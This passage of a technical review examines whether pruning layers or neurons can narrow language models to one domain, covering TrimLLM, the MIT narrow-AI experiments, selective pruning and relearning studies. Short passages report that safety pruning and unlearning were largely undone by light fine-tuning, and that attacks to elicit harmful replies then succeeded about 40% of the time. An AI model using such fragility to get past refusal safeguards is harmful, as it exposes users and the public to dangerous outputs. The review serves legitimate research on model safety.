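Unlike BI, the score in step 3 depends directly on the target domain. After 32 rounds, LLaMA-7B was half its original size and scored 53.1% on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams. A full-sized model trained on the same domain scored 54.6%, so the smaller one retained 95% of the score above chance. It retained 95% in law and 93% in finance. Hu and colleagues claim no loss of accuracy at 50% to 60% compression, but at 60% the model scored 47.5% on MedMCQA, seven points below the full-sized model.

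The choice of which layers to drop seems to matter. A model that kept a random half of its layers reached only 35.0% on MedMCQA. However, that model was made with an older recipe that drops all the unwanted layers before training, so some of the gap between it and TrimLLM may come from TrimLLM's gradual schedule.

Hu and colleagues also tested each specialised model outside its domain, which few pruning studies do. These are the scores of the original model and of two models cut to 40% of its size:

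| Test | Guessing | Original | Medical model | Legal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 25% | 22.4% | 47.5% | 9.1% |
| Law questions | 25% | 32.1% | 12.4% | 39.5% |
| Economics questions | 25% | 33.6% | 14.8% | 18.3% |
| PubMedQA | 33% | 5.2% | 58.9% | 34.5% |
| SciQ (simple science) | 25% | 89.7% | 78.2% | 73.1% |
| PIQA (everyday physics, two options) | 50% | 77.4% | 54.9% | 62.4% |

Hu and colleagues take the medical model's low score on law and the legal model's low score on medicine as support for "layer-wise specialization", the idea that different layers serve different domains. But the medical model's law score is only half of what guessing would give, probably because many replies did not name an option in the expected form. The original model had the same problem on PubMedQA, a medical test where the answer is yes, no or maybe, and scored 5.2%. The legal model scored 34.5%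 on that test after losing 60% of its parameters and training only on law. This training cannot have taught it medicine, but it could have taught it to answer questions in the right form.

SciQ and PIQA are more informative because the original model did well on both. On SciQ, the medical model retained 82% of its above-chance score and the legal model 74%. On PIQA, they retained only 18% and 45%, respectively. Deleting layers may not have caused this loss, because training a model hard on one subject can also make it forget others, as Hu and colleagues note. They did not give the off-domain tests to a full-sized model trained on medicine or law. They also did not retrain the medical model on law to see how quickly its legal ability came back.

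### Multi-step reasoning

More recent experiments confirm that dropping layers harms reasoning, as pruning neurons does. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied models that write thousands of tokens of working before they answer. With one layer removed, Qwen3-8B still benefited from extra thinking time. With two or three removed, its accuracy on competition maths dropped sharply and extra thinking hardly helped, although its MMLU score declined only gradually. After losing two layers, the model repeated a passage at least ten times in every reply to a set of competition problems. Fine-tuning on 10,000 worked maths problems stopped nearly all the repetition, but accuracy stayed far below the original model's.

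Repetition explains only part of the loss. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and scored only the first digit of the answer, so errors in a long reply could not affect the result. Removing a quarter of the layers lowered average accuracy from 72.5% to 29%. Recovery training on answers written by the unpruned models raised it to 51.1%. Chance accuracy was 10%, and the pruned models kept 30% of the original above-chance accuracy before this training and 66% after it.

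They also gave the pruned models the most favourable training they could, using GSM8K's own training problems and adjusting every weight. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, against 79.3% for the intact model. Mistral 7B reached only 11.3%, against 46.1%. Much more training may not be enough either. A public Llama model with half its layers removed was then trained on 94 billion tokens. After some further fine-tuning by Shrestha and colleagues, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the original's score. Its developers report better results after additional training on maths and code, so the loss may not be permanent.

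A medical model needs arithmetic too, so slow recovery of that ability is a drawback, even if it seems useful to someone who wants to delete it. Without a data-filtered baseline, Llama's return to 51.5% does not show whether any arithmetic had survived in the remaining layers.

### Choosing layers for maths in vision-language models

The most direct test of whether the domain matters used models that read images as well as text. Khaki, Safaei and Ginotra (2026), in *Understanding Pruning Regimes in Vision-Language Models through Domain-Aware Layer Selection*, ranked the layers of two Qwen3-VL models, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, once for maths and once for other inputs. For the maths ranking, they showed the model pictures of maths problems with five kinds of instruction, such as to solve the problem or turn it into equations. For the other ranking, they asked for captions, lists of objects,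 counts and descriptions of the main object. In each case, they averaged the cosine similarity between each layer's input and output and removed the layers with the highest averages, always keeping the first and last. They then fine-tuned all the pruned models in the same way on a mixture of maths and general examples.

Khaki and colleagues compare the pruned models with the original before fine-tuning, which makes pruning look more harmful than it was. On questions about charts, fine-tuning alone lowered the intact 4-billion-parameter model from 84.0% to 35.1%. The fairer baseline is the intact model after the same fine-tuning, which they list in an appendix. Against that baseline, removing a quarter of the removable layers from the larger model gave these results:

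| Test | Intact, fine-tuned | Maths ranking | Non-maths ranking | Random layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework maths | 45.0% | 16.0% | 18.2% | 11.3% |
| Competition maths | 64.1% | 25.7% | 28.9% | 22.3% |
| School science | 93.5% | 92.0% | 90.4% | 66.5% |
| Questions about real scenes | 72.3% | 70.5% | 68.8% | 58.4% |
| Fine visual detail | 82.2% | 82.7% | 80.1% | 57.6% |

Choosing layers by similarity score clearly worked better than choosing them at random, but matching the scores to the target domain did not help. The ranking meant to protect maths ability preserved slightly less of it than the other ranking did, and slightly more of everything else. Across two models, three pruning levels and two maths tests, the maths ranking did better in only four of twelve comparisons.

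Khaki and colleagues argue that the domain matters most when few layers are removed. With 10% of layers removed from the smaller model, the maths ranking led by 3.5 points on homework and 4.2 on competition problems. But with the same share removed from the larger model, random removal beat both rankings on both maths tests. With either ranking, the 4-billion-parameter model lost more than half of its maths score and almost none of its school science score when 25% of its layers were removed, so the difficulty of the task mattered far more than the domain of the calibration data.

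### Tasks, subjects and layers

Layers differ in what they contribute. Naim, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *TELL-TALE*, removed layers one at a time, each time choosing the layer whose removal gave the best accuracy on a particular task. The layers that could be removed varied from task to task, and the choice became stable once they used more than 500 test questions, so chance does not explain the variation. Removing one layer from Llama 3.1 8B raised its score on harder GSM8K problems from 39% to 59%. A gain that large probably has more to do with how the model sets out its answer than with better arithmetic.

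The layers that matter most for one task are not necessarily those that matter most for other tasks in the same subject. *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (2026) lists the most important layers for two coding tests, HumanEval and MBPP, and for the math test GSM8K. In one comparison, with eight layers listed per test, HumanEval shares six with GSM8K and only five with MBPP. In another, with ten layers per test, the two coding tests share five layers and neither shares more than three with GSM8K. If each subject had its own important layers, the coding tests should share more layers with each other than with GSM8K in both comparisons.

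Choosing which layers to remove based on one task can also cause damage unrelated to subject matter. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) removed seven layers from Qwen3 8B. When they chose the layers by loss on web text, average perplexity on three collections of text rose from 15.6 to 25.4. When they chose them by how strongly the model preferred the right answers to commonsense questions, perplexity rose to 7,165. The second model still averaged 55.4% on commonsense tests, down from 74.1%, so it could pick answers even though it had lost most of its ability to predict ordinary text.

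On this evidence, dropping layers can't remove one domain and spare another, because layers are too general. Dropping them can remove arithmetic or fluent writing, but medicine and law both need these. Specialisation by domain seems to appear at a finer scale. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) measured the contributions of individual experts in a mixture-of-experts model with eight experts per layer. In early layers, the same experts mattered for arithmetic, languages and facts. In later layers, different experts within the same layer mattered for each of the three.

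## The MIT experiments on cutting general networks down to one skill

Layers are too general to sort by subject, but neurons are much smaller units. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model has about 350,000 feed-forward neurons, so some might be used for Python and little else. Michaud and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) investigated this to build narrow AI, so they hoped pruning would remove the other abilities. They began with toy networks whose skills they had designed, so they could prune for one skill and check whether another disappeared. They then moved to handwritten digits and a small Llama model.

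### Scores and the group-lasso penalty

They rank neurons by measured importance to the domain they want to keep, which they call the ablation score. Because the score is an absolute value, a neuron whose deletion would improve the loss also counts as important and stays. They score every neuron once, before pruning any.

The MIT experiments use the gradient estimate, called the attribution score, where measuring every deletion would take too long. This estimate can be far off. Suppose the loss depends on one weight as L = (w − 2)², and training has brought w to 2.1. The slope there is 0.2, so the estimate (weight times slope) is 2.1 × 0.2 = 0.42, but setting w to zero raises the loss by 3.99, from 0.01 to 4.

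Michaud and colleagues compared the two scores on Python code in Llama-3.2-1B, an open model with 1.2 billion parameters. The logarithms of the scores had a correlation of 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for dimensions of the hidden state. Deleting a dimension removes every weight in every layer that reads or writes it. This is a much bigger change than deleting a neuron, which probably explains why a linear estimate fails for dimensions.

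They also tried to make networks easier to prune through further training with a group-lasso penalty. This training minimises

average loss on the wanted domain + λ · Σ_g √(Σ θ_i²)

The inner sum runs over the weights i of one neuron, the outer sum runs over all neurons g, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two neurons have two nonzero weights between them, 3 and 4. If both weights belong to the same neuron, the penalty is √(9 + 16) = 5. If each neuron has one, the penalty is 3 + 4 = 7. An ordinary penalty on the sum of squares would be 25 either way. Group lasso therefore favours a few strong neurons and many empty ones.

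The penalty pulls each weight towards zero with a force of λ · θ_i / ‖θ_g‖, where ‖θ_g‖ is the square root in the formula. The total pull on a neuron is λ, however small its weights have become, so a neuron that isn't useful for the wanted domain keeps shrinking until its weights are close to zero. In a neuron that is useful for the domain, the loss maintains the useful weights while the penalty shrinks the rest. Group lasso can therefore separate two skills inside a shared neuron, which pruning would have to keep or delete whole.

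### A toy task with simple and composite skills

The toy task is about parity, meaning whether a list of ones and zeros contains an even or an odd number of ones. Some bits of the input act as switches and the rest are data. Each switch stands for a skill and selects certain data bits, and the network has to give the parity of the selected bits. Here is a small example with three switches and the data bits 1 0 1 1 0 1:

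| Switches on | Data bits selected | Their values | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st and 4th | 1, 1 | even (0) |
| B | 2nd and 6th | 0, 1 | odd (1) |
| C | 3rd and 5th | 1, 0 | odd (1) |
| A, B and C | all six | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 | even (0) |

Training gives the network only inputs and correct answers, so it has to learn which bits go with which switch. The last row shows a composite skill, which a network can compute from all six bits at once or by finding the three simple answers (0, 1 and 1) and taking their parity. The second method is easier for a network that already has the simple skills.

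### Why a general network may have to come first

Developers would have less reason to prune a general model if they could train a narrow one from the start. Michaud and colleagues tested whether this works on a larger version of the task, with four switches and 64 data bits. Each switch selects four bits, so the composite skill depends on 16. They trained 40 networks on the four simple skills and the composite together, and 27 learned the composite within two billion examples, most of them within 200 million. None of another 40 networks, trained only on the composite, learned it within two billion examples.

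A network that computes parity from only 15 of the 16 correct bits does no better than guessing, because the missing bit changes the answer half the time. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. Broad training lets the network find the small groups first and then combine them.

However, combining simple answers in a second layer is only part of the explanation. Networks with a single hidden layer can't do this, but 19 of 40 still learned the composite task with broad training, more slowly. Michaud and colleagues also call the task contrived and point out that self-driving cars do not need to train on a broad collection of text.

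Evidence from language models is less dramatic. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026), a study of training a model to forget everything outside one domain, also tested a network that started from random weights. After training only on data for the domain to be kept, the network scored nearly 0% because it had not learned to produce basic language. There may have been too little data to learn a language from. Michaud and colleagues trained language models on Python files alone, and these models did learn to predict Python, though they needed more data than pruned models did. Starting from a general model may therefore reduce the data needed to learn a narrow skill, but it may not be necessary.

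### Pruning for one family of skills

For the pruning test, Michaud and colleagues trained 25 networks on two families of parity skills that share no data bits. Each family has three simple skills that depend on three data bits each, and a composite skill that depends on all nine. The networks have two hidden layers and come in five widths, with five random seeds (the starting points for the random initial weights) for each width.

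The procedure had four steps:

1. They measured each neuron's ablation score on 2,000 examples of the first family's composite skill.
2. They deleted the lowest-scoring neurons, trying many levels of sparsity.
3. They retrained the pruned network for 1,000 steps on the same composite, with 5,000 examples per step.
4. They checked how far they could prune while still recovering 98% accuracy on the first composite, and whether brief retraining could also bring back the second family's composite at that point.

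Without retraining, accuracy on the wanted skill fell quickly as pruning removed neurons. Retraining restored it even at much higher sparsity. But in many networks, retraining also partly restored the second composite, even after the heaviest pruning that the first could survive. In others, pruning for the first family robustly removed the second. These networks differed only in width and random seed, so chance events in training can decide whether pruning will narrow a network.

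The scores of individual neurons help explain this. Some neurons had high scores for most of the skills, including skills from both families. The two families use different data bits and never combine, so no shared step in the calculation requires this overlap. Training did not reward the network for putting each family in its own neurons. Michaud and colleagues relate the problem to polysemantic neurons, which respond to many unrelated kinds of input. One common explanation for such neurons, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so it has to spread features across overlapping sets of neurons.

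### What recovery within 1,000 steps shows

Michaud and colleagues argue that 1,000 training steps on the composite alone are too few to learn it from scratch, so a pruned network that reaches high accuracy in that time must be using something left over from its original training. By this argument, fast recovery shows that pruning spared the mechanism behind a wanted skill or failed to remove the mechanism behind an unwanted one.

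Pruning may have preserved only part of the mechanism, though. Suppose it destroyed the final step that combines the three simple answers but left the neurons that compute those answers. Retraining would then only have to learn the parity of three values, which is much easier than finding nine relevant bits among 18. Such a network would fail the test before retraining and pass it soon afterwards.

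A close baseline would be a network trained only on the first family and then retrained on the second composite for the same 1,000 steps. This toy equivalent of a data-filtered model would take very little compute to train, but Michaud and colleagues do not report one. The earlier result of none in 40 can't serve instead, because that composite depended on 16 bits out of 64. The paper's conclusion that something survived is still convincing, but without this comparison it is hard to tell how much.

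### Group lasso removes the second family

They then trained the networks for 10,000 more steps on the first composite with the group-lasso penalty, recomputed the ablation scores and pruned again. The networks could now be pruned more heavily without losing the wanted skill, and retraining could not recover the second family's composite at any sparsity level. When plotted, one network's connections were dense with no visible structure before this training and sparse afterwards.

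The second skill did not return even at low sparsity, so the penalty seems to have removed most of it before any pruning. While the network trains only on the first composite, no loss from the second family counteracts the penalty on the weights that family uses. Those weights shrink, including the ones in neurons that both families share. Pruning then mainly deletes neurons whose weights are already close to zero.

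This is the clearest case of narrowing in the study, but two controls would strengthen it. One is to train on the wanted skill for 10,000 steps without the group lasso penalty, which would separate the penalty's effect from ordinary forgetting. The other is to try retraining the second skill for longer. A network with a faint remnant of that skill might not recover it within 1,000 steps, but could still relearn it sooner than a network with no trace of it could learn it.

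### Handwritten digits

Michaud and colleagues next compared pruning with two other ways of making a small, narrow network. They started with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and chose the even digits as the target domain. Their general network had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons each and recognised 98.7% of all test digits.

The MIT researchers tried four methods. The first trained small networks from scratch on even digits. The second used distillation, in which a small network learns to reproduce the probabilities that a larger one assigns to each possible answer. These probabilities carry more information than the correct answer alone, such as how much a particular 4 looks like a 9. The third pruned the general network using attribution scores, followed by recovery training. The fourth pruned it using group lasso, deleting each neuron once the combined size of its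 weights fell below 0.05.

The experiments compared how many neurons and training examples each method needed to reach 97% accuracy. Both pruning methods beat distillation and training from scratch. Only heavy pruning could reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. It often worked best to cut the network down quickly, accept a large drop in accuracy and then train without the penalty. Group lasso was very sensitive to its settings.

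Distillation uses the same general network as a teacher, but the small network starts from random weights and learns only from the teacher's answers. A pruned network starts with some of the general network's own weights. These results suggest that those weights remain quite useful even after most of the others have been removed. That helps with compression, but it is a concern when the goal is to remove the ability to recognise odd digits, since the remaining weights may still help the network recognise a 7.

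### Python in Llama-3.2-1B

In the language-model experiments, the wanted domain was Python files from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Further details come from Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, in *Narrow AI*, a public collection of their saved models. They compared these three approaches:

| Method | Starting point | Training on Python |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Random weights, nine sizes from 23 million to 1.6 billion parameters | 100,000 steps |
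| Distillation | Random weights, with the larger Llama-3.1-8B as teacher | Learning to match the teacher's predictions |
| Pruning | Llama-3.2-1B without 50% to 95% of its neurons and 50% to 90% of its hidden-state dimensions | 20,000 recovery steps |

One of the heavier settings deletes 90% of the neurons and half of the hidden-state dimensions. Each feed-forward matrix has neurons along one side and hidden-state dimensions along the other, so this leaves 10% × 50% = 5% of its weights. During recovery training, Michaud and colleagues updated only the remaining weights.

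For a given model size and amount of Python text, pruning gave a substantially lower loss than either alternative. The comparison does not count the text Meta used to train Llama-3.2-1B, so it applies to a developer who already has a general model to prune. Michaud and colleagues call the result tentative because they did not tune the training settings for each model size, and all the models could probably have done better.

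The researchers tried group lasso here too, for 70,000 steps at three penalty strengths. Loss then rose more slowly as they removed neurons, but the penalty slightly worsened the model's predictions even before pruning. Pruning straight away and then retraining restored the lost performance more efficiently, so they used that method for the main comparison. This was a reasonable choice for making a small Python model, but group lasso was the only method that had reliably removed an unwanted skill in the toy networks, and they never tested whether it also does so in a language model.

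### Random pruning works about as well

The MIT researchers also tested how much it mattered which parts they removed. They cut half the neurons and a fifth of the hidden-state dimensions from Llama-3.2-1B, once choosing those with the lowest attribution scores on Python and once choosing at random. The selectively pruned model predicted Python better at first, but the gap closed during recovery training. At step 5,365, the selectively pruned model matched the original model's loss of about 1.3, and the randomly pruned model's loss was 1.301.

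Michaud and colleagues conclude that the skills needed for Python do not seem to sit in a separate set of neurons, or at least not in one that attribution scores can find. If Python depended on one half of the neurons, deleting a random half would destroy much of that set, and the model should take longer to recover. If the skills were instead spread over most neurons, deleting any half would remove about half of the neurons they use. Most neurons would then resemble part B in the earlier four-part example of entanglement, the part that matters for both medicine and law.

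The attribution scores for hidden-state dimensions had a correlation of only 0.05 with the measured effect of deletion, so the "selective" choice of dimensions was close to random. The scores for neurons were much better. A fairer test of where Python is stored would remove only neurons and rank them by measured ablation scores, at least in a sample of layers.

Recovery training may also hide real differences. If its batches were as large as those used for training from scratch, its 5,365 steps covered about 350 million tokens of Python, which is enough for surviving neurons to take over the functions of deleted ones. Other researchers have tested this possibility by removing the neurons behind a single concept. The early advantage of selective pruning shows that the ranking did contain some information about Python. A pruned model that matches the original has still not fully recovered,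 because the original had no extra Python training. An intact model trained on the same text would probably have outperformed both.

Random removal works less well for layers than for neurons. In the experiments by Khaki and colleagues, models with random layers removed remained far behind on school science even after fine-tuning. Random removal can take out a layer that the model needs and that no other layer may be able to replace. Removing a random half of the neurons, by contrast, leaves every layer with many neurons that do related work. The finding therefore supports the idea that skills are spread across neurons, but it doesn't mean that all parts of a network are interchangeable.

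The result suggests that choosing which neurons to keep by their importance for Python may do little to remove knowledge of history or French. If most neurons serve many subjects, deleting half of them damages all these subjects, and training on Python then restores the model's Python skill. The model may end up narrow mainly because it was retrained only on Python. In that case, a model of the same size with randomly chosen neurons might be just as narrow and might regain its other abilities just as easily.

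### The missing test outside Python

Michaud and colleagues did not test the digit networks on odd digits or the Llama models on anything but Python, so these questions have no direct answer. They acknowledge that such tests would have made the study more complete. They also leave open whether a more sophisticated pruning method could separate skills better.

The abstract for the work Michaud and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025 mentions no tests of this kind. The runs listed in the public collection all train on Python, with no evaluation in other domains. No later study appears to have run the missing tests on these models. The collection includes saved models from both selective and random pruning, so other researchers could run the tests without repeating the training.

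A useful test would compare the pruned models with an intact Llama-3.2-1B, given the same Python training, on ordinary prose, history questions and another programming language. The intact model's results would show how much forgetting the Python training causes on its own. Retraining all the models on one of the lost subjects would then show whether pruning makes the loss harder to reverse.

*Exclusive Unlearning* comes closer to testing the outcome, though with a different method. It trains a pretrained model to keep one specified domain and forget the rest, without deleting any parts, and measures ability outside that domain. Harmless abilities declined along with harmful ones, as expected if the model had become narrower. But after further training on just 400 general instruction examples from the Alpaca dataset, attacks meant to draw out harmful replies succeeded about 40% of the time.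 Those examples could hardly have taught the model much harmful material, so the ability to produce it was probably still there. The method's developers recommend it only where nobody will fine-tune the model afterwards.

That failure does not directly apply to pruned models, because fine-tuning cannot use parts that developers have permanently removed. But the remaining parts of a pruned Llama also come from a general model, and Michaud and colleagues found in toy networks that such parts can be enough to restore an unwanted skill.

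### Many circuits or one algorithm

Michaud and colleagues end by asking what makes a general model general. It may have learned many separate circuits, each handling a particular kind of task. A developer could then, in principle, move the circuits for Python into a small model and leave the others behind. Or the model's intelligence may come mostly from one algorithm that it applies to everything. A narrow model as capable as the general one would then need that algorithm too, and it might not be much smaller or much less able in other subjects.

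In the toy task, Michaud and colleagues designed the two families as separate problems, so any neurons they shared were entangled by accident during training. Group lasso could untangle them because there were two mechanisms to separate. If a model uses the same procedure to weigh evidence in medicine and law, regularization cannot remove it from one domain and leave it in the other. Pruning could still remove knowledge specific to law, such as the content of statutes, while leaving the model able to reason about a statute in the prompt.

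The random-pruning result fits both explanations, since neurons would be hard to sort by subject whether the network used separate circuits spread across many neurons or a single shared algorithm. Earlier pruning results point to a mixture of the two. Multi-step reasoning tends to fail first whichever domain the pruning was meant to keep, which suggests that many subjects share some mechanisms. But a model can memorise the year of a battle without knowing the dose of a drug, and Deeb and Roger's tests of unrelated facts rely on this independence.

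A better test would be to apply group lasso to a language model and then measure its performance outside the wanted domain. If the model stayed good at Python but lost history and French, and relearned them no faster than a data-filtered model, that would favour separate circuits. If the penalty always weakened Python before the other subjects were gone, the skills might share an algorithm, though poor training settings could produce the same result. Michaud and colleagues' language-model runs leave the question open, because their group-lasso models predicted Python slightly worse and nobody measured what else those models had lost.

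## Removing the neurons behind one ability and retraining the model

Michaud and colleagues ranked neurons by their importance for the skill they wanted to keep. In *Dissecting Language Models* (2024), Pochinkov and Schoots started from the ability they wanted to remove, mainly coding. They scored every neuron's importance for code and for other text, then deleted those that mattered more for code. They did not retrain the models afterwards, so other studies are needed to show whether retraining restores an ability removed this way.

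### A score that compares two datasets

Their method, selective pruning, gives each neuron n the score

score(n) = importance of n on unwanted text / (importance of n on other text + ε)

Importance here is the average absolute value of the neuron's output, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.2 on other text scores 3. One that averages 2.0 on code and 1.6 on other text scores 1.25, although it is more active on code than the first neuron.

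The division matters because a neuron can be active on one subject only because it is active on all of them. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) reports that silencing the most active 5% of neurons cut medical performance by 62.6%, but that result alone does not show that those neurons were specific to medicine.

In the earlier four-part example, with law as the unwanted domain, part C scores 9, B about 1.1, D 1 and A 0.1. Deleting C barely affects performance on medicine. B has the next-highest score, but performance on medicine depends on B almost as much as performance on law does. Selective pruning should therefore work well at first, then do much more harm to performance on medicine once the parts like C are gone.

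Pochinkov and Schoots deleted 2% of the feed-forward neurons at a time and rescored the rest after each step, because other neurons sometimes take over from deleted ones. The general text, on which the model was meant to stay accurate, came from the Pile, a large general collection, with most of the code filtered out. In OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, accuracy at predicting the next token of code had fallen by about 35% when accuracy on general text had fallen by 5%. When code accuracy had fallen by about 80%, general accuracy had fallen by about 20%.

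The neurons do differ in what they contribute, but they are far from cleanly separated, and the degree of separation varied with the model and the task. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text. Among models of similar size, the largest gap between the two drops was 60 points in OPT-1.3B and 46 in Pythia-1.4B. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, explains the difference, since OPT's developers used it and Pythia's did not.

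Predicting the next token in a code file is also different from writing a working program. Pochinkov and Schoots ask whether they removed knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text laid out like code.

They did compare a pruned image classifier with a data-filtered one. After they pruned the classifier to forget rockets, its accuracy fell from 93.9% to zero on rockets and from 89.8% to 89.4% on other classes. A model trained without rockets scored zero on rockets and 90.1% on the other classes. These scores are close, but Lee and colleagues showed that models with matching outputs can relearn at very different speeds.

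### Smaller targets in newer models

Newer experiments suggest that some abilities depend on a fairly small part of the network. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5 models that Alibaba had specialised for maths or code. They compared each neuron's activity on the specialty with its activity on two distractor tasks, everyday conversation and answering questions about a passage. Deleting the 10% of feed-forward neurons most specific to the specialty reduced accuracy on it to nearly zero.

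The models' replies on the distractor tasks stayed fairly similar to the original replies, though similarity is a weaker test than correctness. On maths and code, the damaged models often wrote incoherent text. The experiment shows that the deleted neurons were necessary for usable answers, but not that they stored the knowledge.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, pruned individual weights instead. They ranked weights by how much they contributed to replies to harmful requests, then set the top-ranked ones to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary instructions. This removed 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-weight model. Harmful replies became much rarer, even under attacks designed to bypass refusals, and most general abilities survived.

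The pruned models could still explain why a request was harmful, and fine-tuning on a few examples largely restored their ability to produce harmful replies. Orgad and colleagues conclude that pruning had disrupted the production of these replies without erasing the knowledge behind them. When they tried the same method on factual knowledge, they could not separate it from other abilities. This is discouraging for narrowing, which often aims to remove knowledge. They also found that the harmful behaviour was easier to separate in models with safety training than in the same models before it, so training can affect how separable a behaviour is.

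### Relearning the names of places

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) pruned a concept and then tracked where it reappeared in the network. They used three small models, DistilBERT (66 million parameters), DistilGPT2 (82 million) and GPT-2. They describe GPT-2 as having 1.5 billion parameters, but their results list 12 layers, which matches the smallest GPT-2, with about 124 million.

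The task was to mark the names of people, places and organisations in news text, and the concept to remove was place names. The procedure had four steps:

1. They trained each model on the task for three epochs, or passes through the training data.
2. They ran labelled sentences through it and ranked every neuron by how much its average output differed between place names and other words.
3. They set the weights of the top-ranked half of all neurons to zero.
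4. They retrained the model on the same task for eight epochs and checked it every two.

The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of marked names that are correct with the share of all names found. A perfect score is 1.

| Model and neurons pruned | Before | After pruning | 2 epochs | 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
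| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT recovered most of its performance within two epochs of retraining. The training set has about 15,000 sentences and 204,000 tokens, so two epochs used roughly 400,000 tokens, which is very few for language-model training. In one run, F1 on place names fell from 0.959 to 0.049, then rose to 0.941 after two epochs.

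The pruning was not very selective, though. The table's scores cover all kinds of names, so DistilBERT had lost the whole task, not just place names. In DistilGPT2, deleting the supposed place-name neurons did less harm than deleting random ones. The randomly pruned model took longer to regain its old score, which Lo and colleagues take as evidence that rapid recovery is specific to pruning concept neurons. But that model's score had also fallen further, and it rose more in the first two epochs (0.111 against 0.069).

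DistilGPT2 ended above its original score, probably because three epochs had not fully trained it. An intact model trained for eight more epochs would be a better comparison than the original.

### Where the concept reappeared

Lo and colleagues tracked the concept using each neuron's saliency, their term for its position in the ranking from step 2. Before pruning, DistilBERT's last layer, layer 6, held 22% of the neurons in the upper half of the ranking, after adjusting for layer size. After pruning and eight epochs of retraining, its share had fallen to 9%, while layer 4's had risen from 14% to 20%. The concept had moved from the end of the network towards the middle. In GPT-2, it spread fairly evenly across the layers.

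The evidence from DistilGPT2 is less reliable. Lo and colleagues report a similar shift, but they give the last layer's share before pruning as 26% in one experiment and 7% in another, although the two models should be nearly the same. Saliency also only ranks neurons, and some will rank highest however weakly the network represents the concept. It can therefore show where place names are strongest, but not how much of the concept has returned.

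Before pruning, for example, the words that most activated one neuron in DistilBERT's layer 5 included "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Thoroughbred". After two epochs of retraining they included "Palestinian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus", and after eight they included "Maltese" and "Malaysian" along with "Bronze" and "Egyptian" again. The neuron had come to respond to place names while keeping some of its earlier role, so the retraining had increased entanglement.

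Lo and colleagues suggest that such neurons were "primed" because they already responded to similar words. They found many neurons like this, but they warn against drawing a definite link. When they pruned the neurons for people's names instead, the neurons in the two layers with the highest average saliency after retraining responded to almost completely different kinds of words than before. Those layers averaged 0.11 and 0.04 on a scale where 1 means that a neuron responds to the same kind of words as before.

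During retraining, a concept may have to move to different neurons because its old ones are missing. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) describes a model that had no parts deleted. Training on corrupted data had damaged its mechanism for comparing numbers, and three epochs of retraining on correct data rebuilt the mechanism in the same attention heads.

### Surviving traces and new learning

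The retraining data for DistilBERT contained about 7,000 labelled place names. The model could have recovered by using knowledge that survived in the other half of its neurons, or by learning from the labels. Lo and colleagues did not compare it with a model that lacked the concept, so the speed of the recovery is not enough to determine how the model recovered.

In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained chess models on whole games but excluded from the loss every move a player made while in check, so the models never received a training signal for escaping check. When they restored that signal, the most advanced models learned the skill with 0.10% to 0.78% of the tokens that an untrained network needed. The figure was 3.1% to 7.5% when counting a short warm-up on other moves.

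The models had learned a lot about escaping check from the rest of chess. When Marosi and Antal scrambled the correct moves by a fixed rule, which made the task equally hard for an untrained network, the same models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens as they did for the real chess rule. A general language model probably has a similar head start on any subject close to what it already knows. Comparing a pruned model with an untrained one therefore exaggerates how much knowledge survived. The same problem weakens the argument from fast recovery in the parity networks.

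A model that once had a skill may have a further advantage in relearning it. In *Lost but not erased* (2026), speech models learned German and then switched entirely to French. They later relearned German in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had never heard it. The advantage disappeared when the experimenters removed the earliest layers. Deleting parts of a model can evidently remove a trace of a lost ability, provided the deletion includes the parts that hold it.

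Traces of a removed ability can also be detected without any training. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) examines questions that pruned language models got wrong when they always chose the most probable next token. In 30.2% of 560 such failures, at least one of ten randomly sampled answers was right, about twice the rate for the unpruned model's own failures. The comparison matters because extra attempts also give a model more chances to guess correctly. The pruned models had no further training before the ten attempts, so at least some of the missing answers were still in their weights.

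### Testing on facts the retraining did not teach

Deeb and Roger's test with unrelated facts avoids the problem of new learning. If T is the set of removed facts used for retraining and V the set used for testing, their measure is

recovery rate = accuracy on V after removal and retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

Retraining the original model in the same way controls for whatever the retraining teaches about the format of the questions. Deeb and Roger also checked that the facts in T did not reveal those in V. They invented people with random birthdays and retrained a model that had never seen any of these birthdays. Its best accuracy on the held-out birthdays was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

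The recovery rate does not correct for guessing, so a model that answers at random still gets a positive value. If the original model scores 80% on four-option questions, random answers give a recovery rate of 31%.

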